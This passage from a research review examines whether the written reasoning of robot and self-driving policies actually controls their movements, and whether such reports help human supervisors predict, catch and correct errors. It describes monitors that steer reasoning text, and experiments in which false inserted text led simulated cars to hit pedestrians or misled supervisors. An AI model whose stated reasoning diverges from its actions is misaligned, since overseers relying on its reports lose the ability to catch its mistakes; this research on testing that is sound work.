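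Here $\mathrm{do}(z_k \leftarrow r)$ means that someone overwrites step $k$ with $r$, $o$ is the observation and $K$ is the number of steps. The left side is the distribution of paths after the change. The right side is the distribution that results if the planner rewrites the later steps to fit the new one, then computes the path from the last step alone. The right side omits the observation, so the camera image can have no further effect after the change. In Foutter and colleagues' example, overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, even though the appropriate action for the image was to stay in the lane.

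A working car could not plan its path from the stated reasoning alone. "Turn right" does not specify where the kerb is, so the planner needs the image to place its waypoints. Many reasoning policies are also designed to let the image influence the action directly. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that the part of Alpamayo that computes the path can draw on everything the language model has processed, including the camera images, the car's recent motion and the reasoning text. A more realistic requirement is that the text should determine the decisions it states, while the image supplies the details. Tests therefore measure how much the movement changes when the text changes, and whether it changes in the way the new text implies.

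Foutter and colleagues consider their definition impractical to train on directly. They tried a reward that judged the reasoning using counterfactual changes taken from stored examples. With this reward, 43.9% of outputs passed all five of their consistency checks, compared with 43.4% for training on the path alone. But those checks measure agreement, so they don't show whether the text gained any influence over the action.

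### Cutting the text short

The simplest intervention is to stop the policy before it has finished writing. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, let an embodied chain-of-thought policy write its first $i$ reasoning steps and then make it output a movement $A_i$ at once. They compare this with $A$, the movement it outputs after all the steps:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A\rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two movements. If the policy would move the gripper by (2, 0, 1) after writing only its plan, and by (0, 3, 1) after the full text, the score is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. A high score means that the later steps changed the movement.

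On LIBERO tasks, the score was notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning, and its movement without text was already close to its final movement. Duan and colleagues suggest this is because the policy started from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without text.

A high score is harder to interpret. The policy had never trained on unfinished text, so a partial chain of thought could disturb its movement just by being unfamiliar. The score also counts a shift away from the object named in the next sentence of the reasoning as much as a shift towards it.

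To save time, Fast ECoT generates all the reasoning steps and the movement in parallel, each from the text of the previous time step. The text shown with a movement therefore cannot have influenced that movement. This usually matters little for the plan, since on average only 8.4% of its content changes from one step to the next, but the positions of objects change more often.

### Replacing the text, with controls

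Replacing a statement tests its content more directly, but it needs controls. Two driving studies, by Manalu and colleagues and by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, together provide the parts of a sound procedure:

1. Save the image, the instruction, the policy's own text and the random noise from which it starts computing the movement.
2. Put the unchanged text back in through the editing software. The movement should be identical. Nguyen and colleagues got a difference of exactly zero in all 24 of their experiments.
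3. Reword the text without changing its meaning, and measure how far the movement shifts.
4. Change the meaning, measure the shift again, and subtract the shift from step 3.
5. Check whether the movement shifted in the direction that the new text implies.
6. Blank the camera images and use the resulting shift as a scale.

With $a_{\text{own}}$ for the path from the model's own text, $a_T$ for the path after an edit and $a_{\text{para}}$ for the path after rewording, step 4 gives

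$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{own}}),$$

where $D$ is the average distance between waypoints. If a false sentence moves the path by 0.9 metres and a harmless rewording moves it by 0.3, the change of meaning accounts for 0.6.

Manalu and colleagues edited the text in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with dots of the same length, inserted the decision from another scene, had a language model write a false decision, and negated the decision with a template. For example, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" became "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". The table gives the shift each edit caused as a share of the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

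| Model and dataset | Deleted | Dots | Another scene's decision | False decision | Negated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA's data | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's data | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's data | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

The paths that AutoVLA and ORION plan depend much more on whether text is present than on its content. Content matters more for Alpamayo-1.5. Deleting its text moves the path no more than rewording it does, but putting a false decision in the text moves the path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras does. A developer who only deleted the text would wrongly conclude that it has no effect on Alpamayo-1.5.

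The two models rank in the opposite order on agreement between text and path. AutoVLA's path ended on the side stated in its text far more often than Alpamayo-1.5's did, but AutoVLA's driving depended less on the content of the text.

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the image an object that the model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and had the model generate new text and a new path. This test is similar to Foutter and colleagues' case of the fallen tree. The new text never cited the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always follow the manoeuvre described in the new text. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

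### When the words match but do not matter

Distances alone cannot show whether a path moved in the right direction, so Nguyen and colleagues checked direction in the driving simulator CARLA. ORION's text and speed agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario, and its text affected its path. The researchers took text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step on an empty road.

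| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's text affects its path, but not because of what the text means. The effect persisted when the words were shuffled into nonsense, and repeating one meaningless word nearly doubled it. Of the texts that the researchers wrote themselves, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake harder. ORION's words and driving probably agree because both respond to the same image.

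Alpamayo-1.5's planned path changed with the meaning of the text. On the same empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the path by 0.39 metres over two seconds, text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the simulated car drove on this road with the text about a car ahead, it covered 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. The accelerating text made no clear difference to the distance driven. On another route, where the model kept stopping for speed bumps and animals that were not there, it failed all four trials with its own text and completed all four with the accelerating text.

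The researchers then placed obstacles in the simulated road and replaced the model's own text with a false statement that the road was clear. The car had always stopped when the model used its own text. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four trials out of four and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it still stopped for a parked car that filled the lane. A policy that fully met Foutter and colleagues' definition would have hit the parked car too. Giving the text more influence over the car's actions makes it a better explanation of them, but also lets a false statement about the scene cause a crash.

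These effects would probably be smaller on a real road. Alpamayo trained on real camera images, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that unfamiliar simulated images may weaken its vision and make it rely more on the text. Manalu and colleagues used recorded real-world driving and still found that Alpamayo-1.5 responded to content more consistently than the other models, which makes the basic result more credible.

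Both studies found weaker effects in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 received, but note that it also has a stronger language model and more training data. Manalu and colleagues describe the extra training as the only difference between the models. The cause is uncertain until someone compares versions that differ in just one respect.

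### A wrong instruction and the right text

Robot arms pose a different problem, because the instruction often names the same object as the reasoning text. If both name the stove and the robot turns on the stove, either could have caused the action. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separated their effects by making the reasoning text contradict the instruction.

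The tested policy, DeepThinkVLA, has 2.9 billion parameters. It writes a reasoning text, outputs ten movements at once, and then writes again. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) argues that the text makes acting easier to learn. Many movements could satisfy a general instruction, but a written step narrows them to a specific one.

Trinh and colleagues used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which all take place in one scene with the same objects, so the policy can identify the task only from the text. Software replaced each object name with another, so "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". In the most important condition, the policy received this wrong instruction with correct reasoning. To get this reasoning, the researchers ran the policy on the current image with the right instruction, kept what it wrote and discarded the movements. Each condition had 600 attempts.

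| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Right | The policy's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the right instruction | 59.3% |

Supplying the correct text raised success by 47.8 points, with gains on all ten tasks. Because nothing else in the input still named the original goal, this is strong evidence that the text's content affects what the arm does and doesn't just restate what the image already determined.

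Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues registered a prediction that success would end 5 to 15 points below the untouched level, but it ended 38.0 points below. The text made up for a little over half of the damage, rather than almost all of it, as they had expected. The recovery also varied widely by task. Success rose from 3.3% to 90.0% at turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% at putting the wine bottle on the rack.

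The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Supplying the correct text also removed a false one, and no condition combined a wrong instruction with no text. Without any text, the policy might have succeeded in some of those attempts, because "Turn on the cream cheese box" still contains a clue, as only one task in the scene involves turning something on. Inserting text also duplicated the markers around it. In one check, reinserting the policy's own text changed its first movement by at most 0.024, compared with 0.092 for that movement's largest shift in position, but the researchers did not measure the effect on success.

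### Correcting the text as the policy writes it

Trinh and colleagues could supply a correct text because they had the right instruction. A deployed robot needs another way to find its mistakes. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called TRUST that reads the camera images and the text written so far, then estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct. TRUST has no access to the policy's internal states and does not change the policy's weights.

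When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST steers the next word. It takes the ten tokens that the policy considers most likely and adjusts their probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{TRUST}}(w\mid s) \propto \pi(w\mid s)\,\exp\{\beta\,(g(s,w)-\bar g)\}.$$

Here $s$ is the observation and the text so far, $\pi(w\mid s)$ is the policy's own probability for token $w$, $g(s,w)$ is the monitor's score for the text with $w$ added, and $\bar g$ is the average score of the ten candidates. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering and was 15 for driving. Suppose there were only two candidates, "accelerate" with probability 0.9 and "decelerate" with 0.1, and the monitor scored them −0.1 and +0.1. The weights would become $0.9e^{-1.5} = 0.20$ and $0.1e^{1.5} = 0.45$, so the probability of "decelerate" would rise from 10% to 69%.

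Karnik and colleagues distinguish *correctability*, whether the monitor can find and fix false text, from *actionability*, whether the fix changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction. TRUST did well on correctability with both policies they tested.

| Policy and type of claim | Correct before | Correct with TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, whole text | 75.9% | 90.0% |
| DeepThinkVLA, whether it holds an object | 69.3% | 90.2% |
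| DeepThinkVLA, what to do next | 68.8% | 85.9% |
| DeepThinkVLA, where things are | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| DeepThinkVLA, which object it is | 94.4% | 93.1% |

These percentages describe only scenes where the model was inconsistent, so the 75.9% does not measure how often it writes false text in ordinary driving. For each scene, the researchers sampled six texts at a raised temperature, a setting that makes the output more varied, and kept the scene only if some of the texts contradicted each other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then labelled each text, and the researchers dropped unclear cases. The test scenes were a held-out part of this collection.

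The selection also leaves out a dangerous kind of error, in which the model makes the same mistake in every text. If the model invents the same stopped van in all six texts, they don't contradict each other about the van, so TRUST neither trains on the scene nor is tested on it unless the texts conflict about something else.

The labels also depend on the judge. When a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated a random sample of 100 scenes, the improvement was smaller, from 67.8% to 79.5%. By that judge's labels, the monitor caught 71.2% of the false texts, compared with 86.4% in the main test.

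### Fewer crashes in hard driving scenes

In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text saying it would accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although the car was approaching a yellow arrow for its left turn. When Karnik and colleagues replaced that text with text about stopping for the arrow, the model planned a path on which the car slowed towards a stop. The lowest error among six sampled paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

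The car then drove 888 recorded scenes in a simulator. In 300 of these, the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. On these hard scenes, TRUST cut the collision rate from 15.33% to 10.67%, a relative reduction of 30.4%. The table converts the percentages into counts. Its middle column is for a simpler method, in which the policy writes four texts and acts on the one the monitor scores highest.

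| Scenes | Collisions, own text | Collisions, best of four texts | Collisions, TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hard scenes | 46 | 46 | 32 |
| The other 588 scenes | 98 | 99 | 104 |
| All 888 | 144 | 145 | 136 |

The policy and the scenes were the same in every column, so the text caused the difference in results. On the hard scenes, steering prevented 14 collisions, a statistically significant reduction, but near misses rose from 15 to 18. Steering may also have added six collisions on the other scenes, and the reduction in collisions over all the scenes was too small to rule out chance.

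Choosing scenes by how badly the first run went favours any second run, because an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a better one. The best-of-four method had the same advantage, but its collisions did not fall. TRUST's benefit on hard scenes is therefore probably real, though the 30.4% figure does not predict results in ordinary driving.

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the car slowed after the model wrote that it would brake. They counted a statement as carried out if the car's speed fell within the next second, but they report totals, not the share of statements carried out. With TRUST, braking statements on the hard scenes rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed change after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. The larger total is mostly due to the number of statements, which more than doubled.

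If those totals are sums over all the statements, the average drop in speed was almost nothing: 0.003 metres per second before steering and 0.004 with it. The model may often repeat that it is stopping when the car has already stopped. The totals are therefore weak evidence that the car does what a given sentence announces. Comparing whole drives in which only the text differed gives much better evidence that the text affects the driving.

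### True statements that did not help a robot arm

DeepThinkVLA's text also became more accurate, but its performance did not improve. Karnik and colleagues ran it 1,509 times on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with distracting objects and changed textures and lighting. Success was 78.9% with its own text and 78.3% with TRUST. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

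They then checked whether the gripper did what was stated in the text. About 81% of the texts included an intention to grasp or release. Over the next ten movements, the gripper moved more than 2 millimetres in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and stayed within 2 millimetres in 76.1%. When the stated intention was to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. With TRUST, movement in the stated direction rose to 14.0% and movement the opposite way fell to 10.4%.

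The 9.0% probably understates how often the robot eventually does what it writes. The robot can write "pick up the bowl" while its arm is still on the way, and the arm may finish ten movements before the gripper reaches the bowl. Cases in which the gripper moved the wrong way are harder to explain, and the word "release" was a poor guide to what the gripper would do next.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the text in the same 100 episodes each time.

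| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct text | 89% |
| Own text, claim about holding an object reversed | 87% |
| Own text, object identity changed | 87% |
| Own text, positions reversed | 88% |
| Own text, next action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, although with 100 episodes the test could miss an effect of several points. Between 18.6% and 26.7% of the edited stretches had a gripper command that differed from the original run, but gibberish and missing text caused about as many differences as the meaningful edits. No edit measurably changed how close the gripper came to the target. This result is disappointing because DeepThinkVLA's developers had used reinforcement learning to strengthen the link between its text and its actions.

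### How one policy can give both results

Trinh and colleagues found that correct text could help DeepThinkVLA do the right task despite a wrong instruction, while Karnik and colleagues found that it performed as well with no text as with correct text. The results conflict less when we consider what other information the policy had. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, the instruction was right, and the policy could tell whether it was holding the cup from the images of two cameras, one of them on the wrist, so a correct sentence about the grasp added little. In Trinh and colleagues' test, only the text mentioned the correct goal.

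Trinh and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When they renamed objects in the text but left the instruction unchanged, the success rate fell by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal in their first set of runs. It fell by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the three other sets of LIBERO tasks, where the scene reveals more about what to do.

The two groups' results still conflict on one point. Both groups changed the objects named in the text while the instruction was right, but Trinh and colleagues saw success fall, while Karnik and colleagues saw it go from 86% to 87%. The mix of tasks could explain some of this difference. Trinh and colleagues' losses average about 8 points over the four sets, whereas Karnik and colleagues' results, within their margin of error, are consistent with a loss of at most 5. The mix therefore can't fully explain the difference unless Karnik and colleagues' 100 episodes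 included few LIBERO-Goal tasks.

The choice of replacement names may matter too. Trinh and colleagues watched a robot try five times to turn on the stove with names replaced in its text. It succeeded in the three attempts where the new name belonged to something absent from the scene, such as a basket. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese on the table, and the robot failed because it went for the cream cheese. Five attempts are weak evidence, but a developer who runs this test should use names of objects that are in the scene.

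### Does the text decide which object, but not how or when to move?

One possible conclusion from the two studies is that DeepThinkVLA's text determines which object the arm goes for, while the image determines how and when it moves. Trinh and colleagues also shuffled the sentences, reversed the direction words and inserted random tokens, but none of these hurt performance as much as renaming the objects. When Karnik and colleagues reversed the claims about grasping and the next action, success did not fall.

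The evidence does not yet support that conclusion, because nobody has tested statements about the object and statements about the action under the same conditions. Trinh and colleagues found their largest effect when the reasoning text named the right object and the instruction was wrong. Karnik and colleagues changed the stated action only when the instruction was right. A fair test would give the robot an instruction with the wrong action, such as "close the drawer", and a reasoning text that correctly says to open it. If the arm opened the drawer, that would suggest the text can determine the action as well as the object.

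Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, offer some support from driving. At the carmaker Li Auto, they trained a model on two tasks. In the first, it writes a reasoning text and then gives a navigation command, such as a direction. In the second, it outputs a path to a target. They then changed only the reasoning text. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the model's commands that are right with the share of the right commands that it finds.

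| Reasoning text | Navigation score (F1) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Its own, with directions inverted | 16.80% | 1.88 m |
| An unrelated text | 11.84% | 2.00 m |

False text ruined the commands and barely affected the paths. Lin and colleagues also measured how much the text supported the correct answer,

$$c_r = \log p(d\mid v,p,r) - \log p(d\mid v,p,\tilde r),$$

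where $d$ is the correct decision, $v$ the image, $p$ the prompt, $r$ the reasoning text and $\tilde r$ meaningless padding of the same length. The average was 1.81 for commands and 0.09 for paths. With natural logarithms, the text made a correct command about six times as likely and a correct path only about 1.1 times as likely.

Copying could explain this result, even though it looks like "which, but not how". A navigation command is only a word or two, and the reasoning text may already contain it, so a model that copied "left" from its text into its answer would produce the same collapse. Lin and colleagues argue that inverting only the directions rules out simple word matching, but that edit would also change the answer of a model that merely copies the direction. The result shows that the text controls the command, but it is weaker evidence that the text controls the vehicle, because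 controlling a vehicle requires the path.

Alpamayo-1.5 is the clearest counterexample to the general claim. Its text changed how soon and how hard the car slowed down, but its statements about going left or right matched the endpoint of its path no better than chance. So the text controls different things in different models, and a developer has to test each kind of statement that a supervisor will rely on.

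How much the text influences the action also depends on training. Lin and colleagues trained another version on examples split equally between those with the text before the decision and those with it after. When this version wrote its text first, the text's contribution to the command fell from 1.81 to 0.31, although the navigation score hardly changed (71.71%, compared with 72.14%). The same version scored 74.04% when it decided first. Policies trained to act both with and without their text, to save time, may likewise come to depend less on it. A developer would have to repeat the intervention after such training, because the change would not show up in the score or the text.

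## Testing whether reports help people understand and correct the robot

Even text that controls a robot's movement is useful to a supervisor only if it helps them do something better, such as predict the next movement, notice a mistake, stop the robot, correct it, or work out afterwards what went wrong. The same report can help with one of these tasks and hinder another. For the arm that wrongly learned to slide whichever cube is on the left, the description "slide blue quickly" is true and good enough for a log, but it misleads anyone predicting what the arm will do after the cubes are swapped.

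Each use therefore needs its own test.

| Use of the report | Task for the participant | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Watch some runs, then say what the robot will do in a changed scene | Share of correct predictions |
| Notice a mistake | Watch good and bad runs and mark the bad ones | Mistakes caught, false alarms |
| Stop the robot | The same, live, with a working stop button | Time to stop, and whether the arm stopped before contact |
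| Correct it | Interrupt and tell the robot what to do | Task success after the correction |
| Learn afterwards | Study the recording of a failed run | Correct cause, workable fix, time taken |

In every test, one group should get no report, one a true report and one a plausible false report, while all three watch the same movements. Comparing the first two groups gives the benefit $b$ of true reports, and comparing the first and third gives the harm $h$ of false ones. If a share $f$ of the reports is false, the net effect is

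$$(1-f)\,b - f\,h,$$

which falls to zero at $f = b/(b+h)$. Suppose people stop 60% of the robot's mistakes without reports, 80% with true ones and 30% with false ones. Then $b$ is 20 points, $h$ is 30, and the reports do more harm than good once 40% of them are false. For this test, $f$ has to be the share of false reports among the robot's mistakes. That can be much higher than the overall share, since models describe failures worst.

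### Predicting what the robot will do

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) tests how well people can predict a robot's behaviour. Participants watch demonstrations that illustrate one feature of a policy, such as how strongly the robot avoids mud, and then predict what it will do in an environment they have not seen. The study compares three ways of questioning people as they learn, but a developer could use the same procedure to compare reports instead.

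The new environment matters because an announcement already describes the movement it comes with. Anyone who has just read "slide blue quickly" can predict that the arm will slide the blue cube. Asking about swapped cubes tests whether the reader understands how the arm chooses.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people guess a language model's answer to a question twice, first without the model's explanation and then with it. They are instructed to guess what the model will answer, even if they think that answer is wrong. Robot studies need the same instruction, since people asked what a robot arm will do may describe what it ought to do. Some participants should also guess twice without an explanation, because a second look may improve a guess by itself.

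With robots, numbers have so far helped people more than sentences have. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. For each of 16 household tasks, participants read up to four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts for a similar task it had already attempted. They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing.

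Only the estimated success rate significantly improved predictions, and people who had it were still right only 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded at about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who predicted success every time would have done at least as well. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall, because it counted a neutral answer about confidence as a prediction of failure. The estimates were actually the robots' real success rates, and a robot's own estimate would probably be less accurate.

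Most participants called the descriptions of failures useful (63% for likely failures and 71% for past ones), but the descriptions did not significantly improve their predictions. The test was partly unfair, because Sheidlower and colleagues scored only whether people expected the robot to succeed, while a description such as "the robot may grasp the can and then halt" is about how it fails.

### Noticing a mistake and stopping the robot

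People who supervise robots already use their own cues to decide when to step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a robot as it explored an area waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. Experienced operators gave it more time and stepped in when it became inefficient or failed. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. *Q-OIL* (2026) found a similar pattern in about 2,000 simulated runs with eight participants, who tended to take over when the robot stopped making progress.

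Anyone watching can see that a robot has stalled, but an arm moving smoothly towards the wrong object doesn't look like a failure, so reports could help most with that error. A study that includes only stalls will make reports look useless, while one that includes only wrong-object errors will exaggerate their value. Studies should include both kinds of failure and score them separately.

Wu and colleagues' robot planned to pick up the soup and then took the cream cheese, and a test could be based on this error. Participants supervise an arm that has to fetch soup but reaches for cream cheese in some runs. In those runs, one group reads "pick up the cream cheese" before the arm moves, another reads "pick up the soup", and the third reads nothing. The test measures the time from the arm's first turn towards the cream cheese until the participant presses the button. This time can be negative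 for the group that reads the true report, which would mean that the report warned participants before the arm turned.

The score also has to count needless stops:

$$D = P(\text{stop}\mid\text{mistake}) - P(\text{stop}\mid\text{no mistake}).$$

Suppose people without reports stop 50% of bad runs and 10% of good ones, so $D$ is 0.40. With reports, they stop 30% and 2%, and $D$ falls to 0.28. They interrupt the robot less and would probably say they trust it more, but they miss more of its mistakes.

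### Correcting the robot by rewriting its text

Zawalski and colleagues tested correction with their embodied chain-of-thought policy on a real robot arm. They chose three of the policy's hardest types of task: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up something that was not yellow. An operator could interrupt each attempt once and give feedback in ordinary language, such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT then rewrote the policy's reasoning text to fit the feedback, and the policy kept the rewritten text for five steps before writing its own again.

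Success rose from 32% to 80%. Zawalski and colleagues also gave one correction per attempt to two policies without reasoning text, OpenVLA and the larger RT-2-X, using ChatGPT to work the feedback into the instruction. Both improved less. This is good evidence that correcting a robot through its reasoning text can be effective, provided that, as Trinh and colleagues point out, the policy's movements depend on that text.

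Successful corrections are weak evidence that reading the robot's text helped the operator. An operator who sees the gripper approach a hammer does not need the text to know that something is wrong, and an operator can say "release the mushroom now!" without knowing the robot's reasoning. To find out what reading adds, a study would need to compare operators who can see the text with operators who can see only the robot, and let both groups give the same kind of feedback. A third group should interrupt without saying anything useful, in case restarting the policy is enough to help. Some operators should also receive a plausible but false text, to test whether it leads them to "correct" a robot that was doing the right thing.

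Ordinary users may not correct a robot as well as a researcher does. In *Q-OIL*, the participants were familiar with controlling robots remotely, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Developers should therefore measure whether the task succeeds after a correction, because counting corrections alone could reward people for interfering.

A report might also help by telling people which correction the robot needs. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study in which people give a real Franka arm new demonstrations after it has learned the wrong priorities. In one task the robot has not properly learned to account for a nearby person, and in another, for a laptop. The study compares an explanation of what the robot has failed to learn with a bare request for demonstrations and with a request made after the participant has watched the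 robot make its mistake. Watching is the right comparison because people are good at it and it requires no extra system.

In other cases there is no movement to watch. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) used a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that offers its user a set of possible actions. When the robot did not offer to grasp a cup or a thermos bottle, the experimenters asked it why and resolved the problem with it in conversation, after which it offered the action. This shows that the exchange can work technically, but because the experimenters asked the questions, we still don't know whether a wheelchair user would know what to ask or understand the answer.

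### Working out afterwards what went wrong

RONAR, the narrator that Wang and colleagues built for a mobile home robot, is the system here with the most direct test of this use. It turns sensor logs into sentences in three steps:

1. The software picks out "key events", the moments when the camera images, joint readings or planner's status change.
2. It writes three summaries of each key event. One lists nearby objects with their distances and relative positions. Another gives the state of every joint, first as numbers and then in words, such as "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much". The last gives the plan, the current step and the outcomes of earlier steps.
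3. A language model combines the summaries with its own earlier narration, so that it does not repeat itself, and writes the next passage.

The user chooses how detailed that passage is. *Alert* mode includes only what needs the user's attention. *Info* mode gives a few sentences without numbers or the names of parts, and *Debug* mode includes everything.

To test whether narration helps people find failures, Wang and colleagues showed 24 participants four recordings in which the robot failed while putting a cup in a sink. Each participant saw each recording once, with a different display each time:

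- the video alone
- the video with graphs of all the sensor readings
- the video with key images and the planner's status
- the same display with RONAR's narration added

Each of the 24 possible pairings of recordings and displays was used once, so an easy failure could not give one display an advantage. Participants typed the time of the failure, were told the correct time, and then explained the cause in one or two sentences. Three robotics experts marked the explanations.

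The display with narration did best overall. People who used it were about as accurate as those who saw only the video, but took significantly less time. Graphs of raw sensor readings did not make people more accurate than video did, so the benefit came from selecting and wording the data. The display with key images is the best control because it differs from the narrated display only in lacking the narration.

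In one recording, the robot's extended arm had caught on a chair outside the camera's view. Most participants thought the robot had failed to find the sink. RONAR reported in its narration that the arm was slightly extended while the robot was turning quickly, and warned of a possible obstruction. This pointed the reader towards the right cause, even though the narration didn't name the chair.

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that RONAR makes recovery from failures more efficient, but their participants only found and explained failures in recordings and did not have to get a robot working again. The study also included no false narration, so it did not measure how many people would repeat a wrong cause if the narration gave one. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that the two rounds of summarising make the system slow on a live robot.

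*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) comes closer to testing recovery. Participants first diagnosed six simulated failures without any explanation, one for each possible cause, which gave each person a baseline score. They then diagnosed more failures with one type of explanation or with none, naming both the cause and a fix each time. To be complete, the design would also need a group given a plausible but wrong cause.

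In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had people fill a shelf together with a robot that sometimes failed and needed their help. The explanations varied in whether they covered the failed action, its cause and what the robot had done before. How often people resolved a failure depended on both the type of failure and how much the explanation covered. So a developer who tests explanations only for dropped objects cannot assume that the best one will also be best for a blocked path.

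### When a false report sounds right

False explanations affect people differently depending on whether they can see the error. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each scenario appeared three times, with the same correct driving but a different explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the true explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". In the second version, the car said the pedestrian was a cyclist, and in the third it also said it was merging right.

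| Measure | True | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Participants rated the driving lower even though it never changed. Their confidence fell by roughly another half point when the announced action would have caused a crash.

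This result may be reasonable, although Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. Someone who hears a car call a pedestrian a cyclist has some reason to doubt its perception. That doubt is justified if the car uses the same perception to steer, but not if a separate text generator made the error. Passengers cannot tell which, so wrong explanations can make them lose confidence in a car that drives well. The study had no group without explanations, so it does not show whether true explanations raised confidence.

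These errors were also easy to catch, because viewers could see the pedestrian. When people cannot check a claim so easily, explanations can have the opposite effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Training robots to write more coherent text may therefore remove the contradictions that would have alerted a reader, unless it also removes the underlying errors.

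People do not necessarily learn from experience how far to trust an assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found no significant evidence that people adjusted their reliance to the quality of an assistant's advice unless they learned the true answers. Even with that feedback, reliance on consistently unhelpful advice fell to about chance only among people who had been very confident in their own answer. A supervisor who reads a robot's "cup placed" reports all day without looking in the cupboard gets no such feedback. Studies of robot reports should therefore tell participants the real outcome after each run in some sessions but not in others.

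Both results come from text on a screen, and people may respond differently to a machine that moves. But *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study with a home healthcare robot, found a similar pattern. When the robot's account contradicted a person's memory, participants were more likely to side with the robot, usually assuming that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. This excess trust appeared whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency.

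### Trust should follow reliability

Wulff and colleagues argue that announcements prevent a loss of trust, but they did not test this on people. They also assume that the trust is worth keeping. If a robot behaves unexpectedly because it is unreliable, people should trust it less, and a report that prevents this harms them.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes the aim as appropriate reliance, where people rely on a system when it can do the job and not otherwise. Average trust is a poor indicator of whether they do. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling, so a questionnaire cannot measure it.

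Much of the evidence for explanations fails this standard. *UniDrive* (2026) showed 25 drivers two models' explanations of the same scenes side by side and asked which model they would trust more in their own car. They chose UniDrive's in 82% of cases. This shows which explanations the drivers preferred, but they didn't have to rely on either model, and they might also have preferred a confident false explanation.

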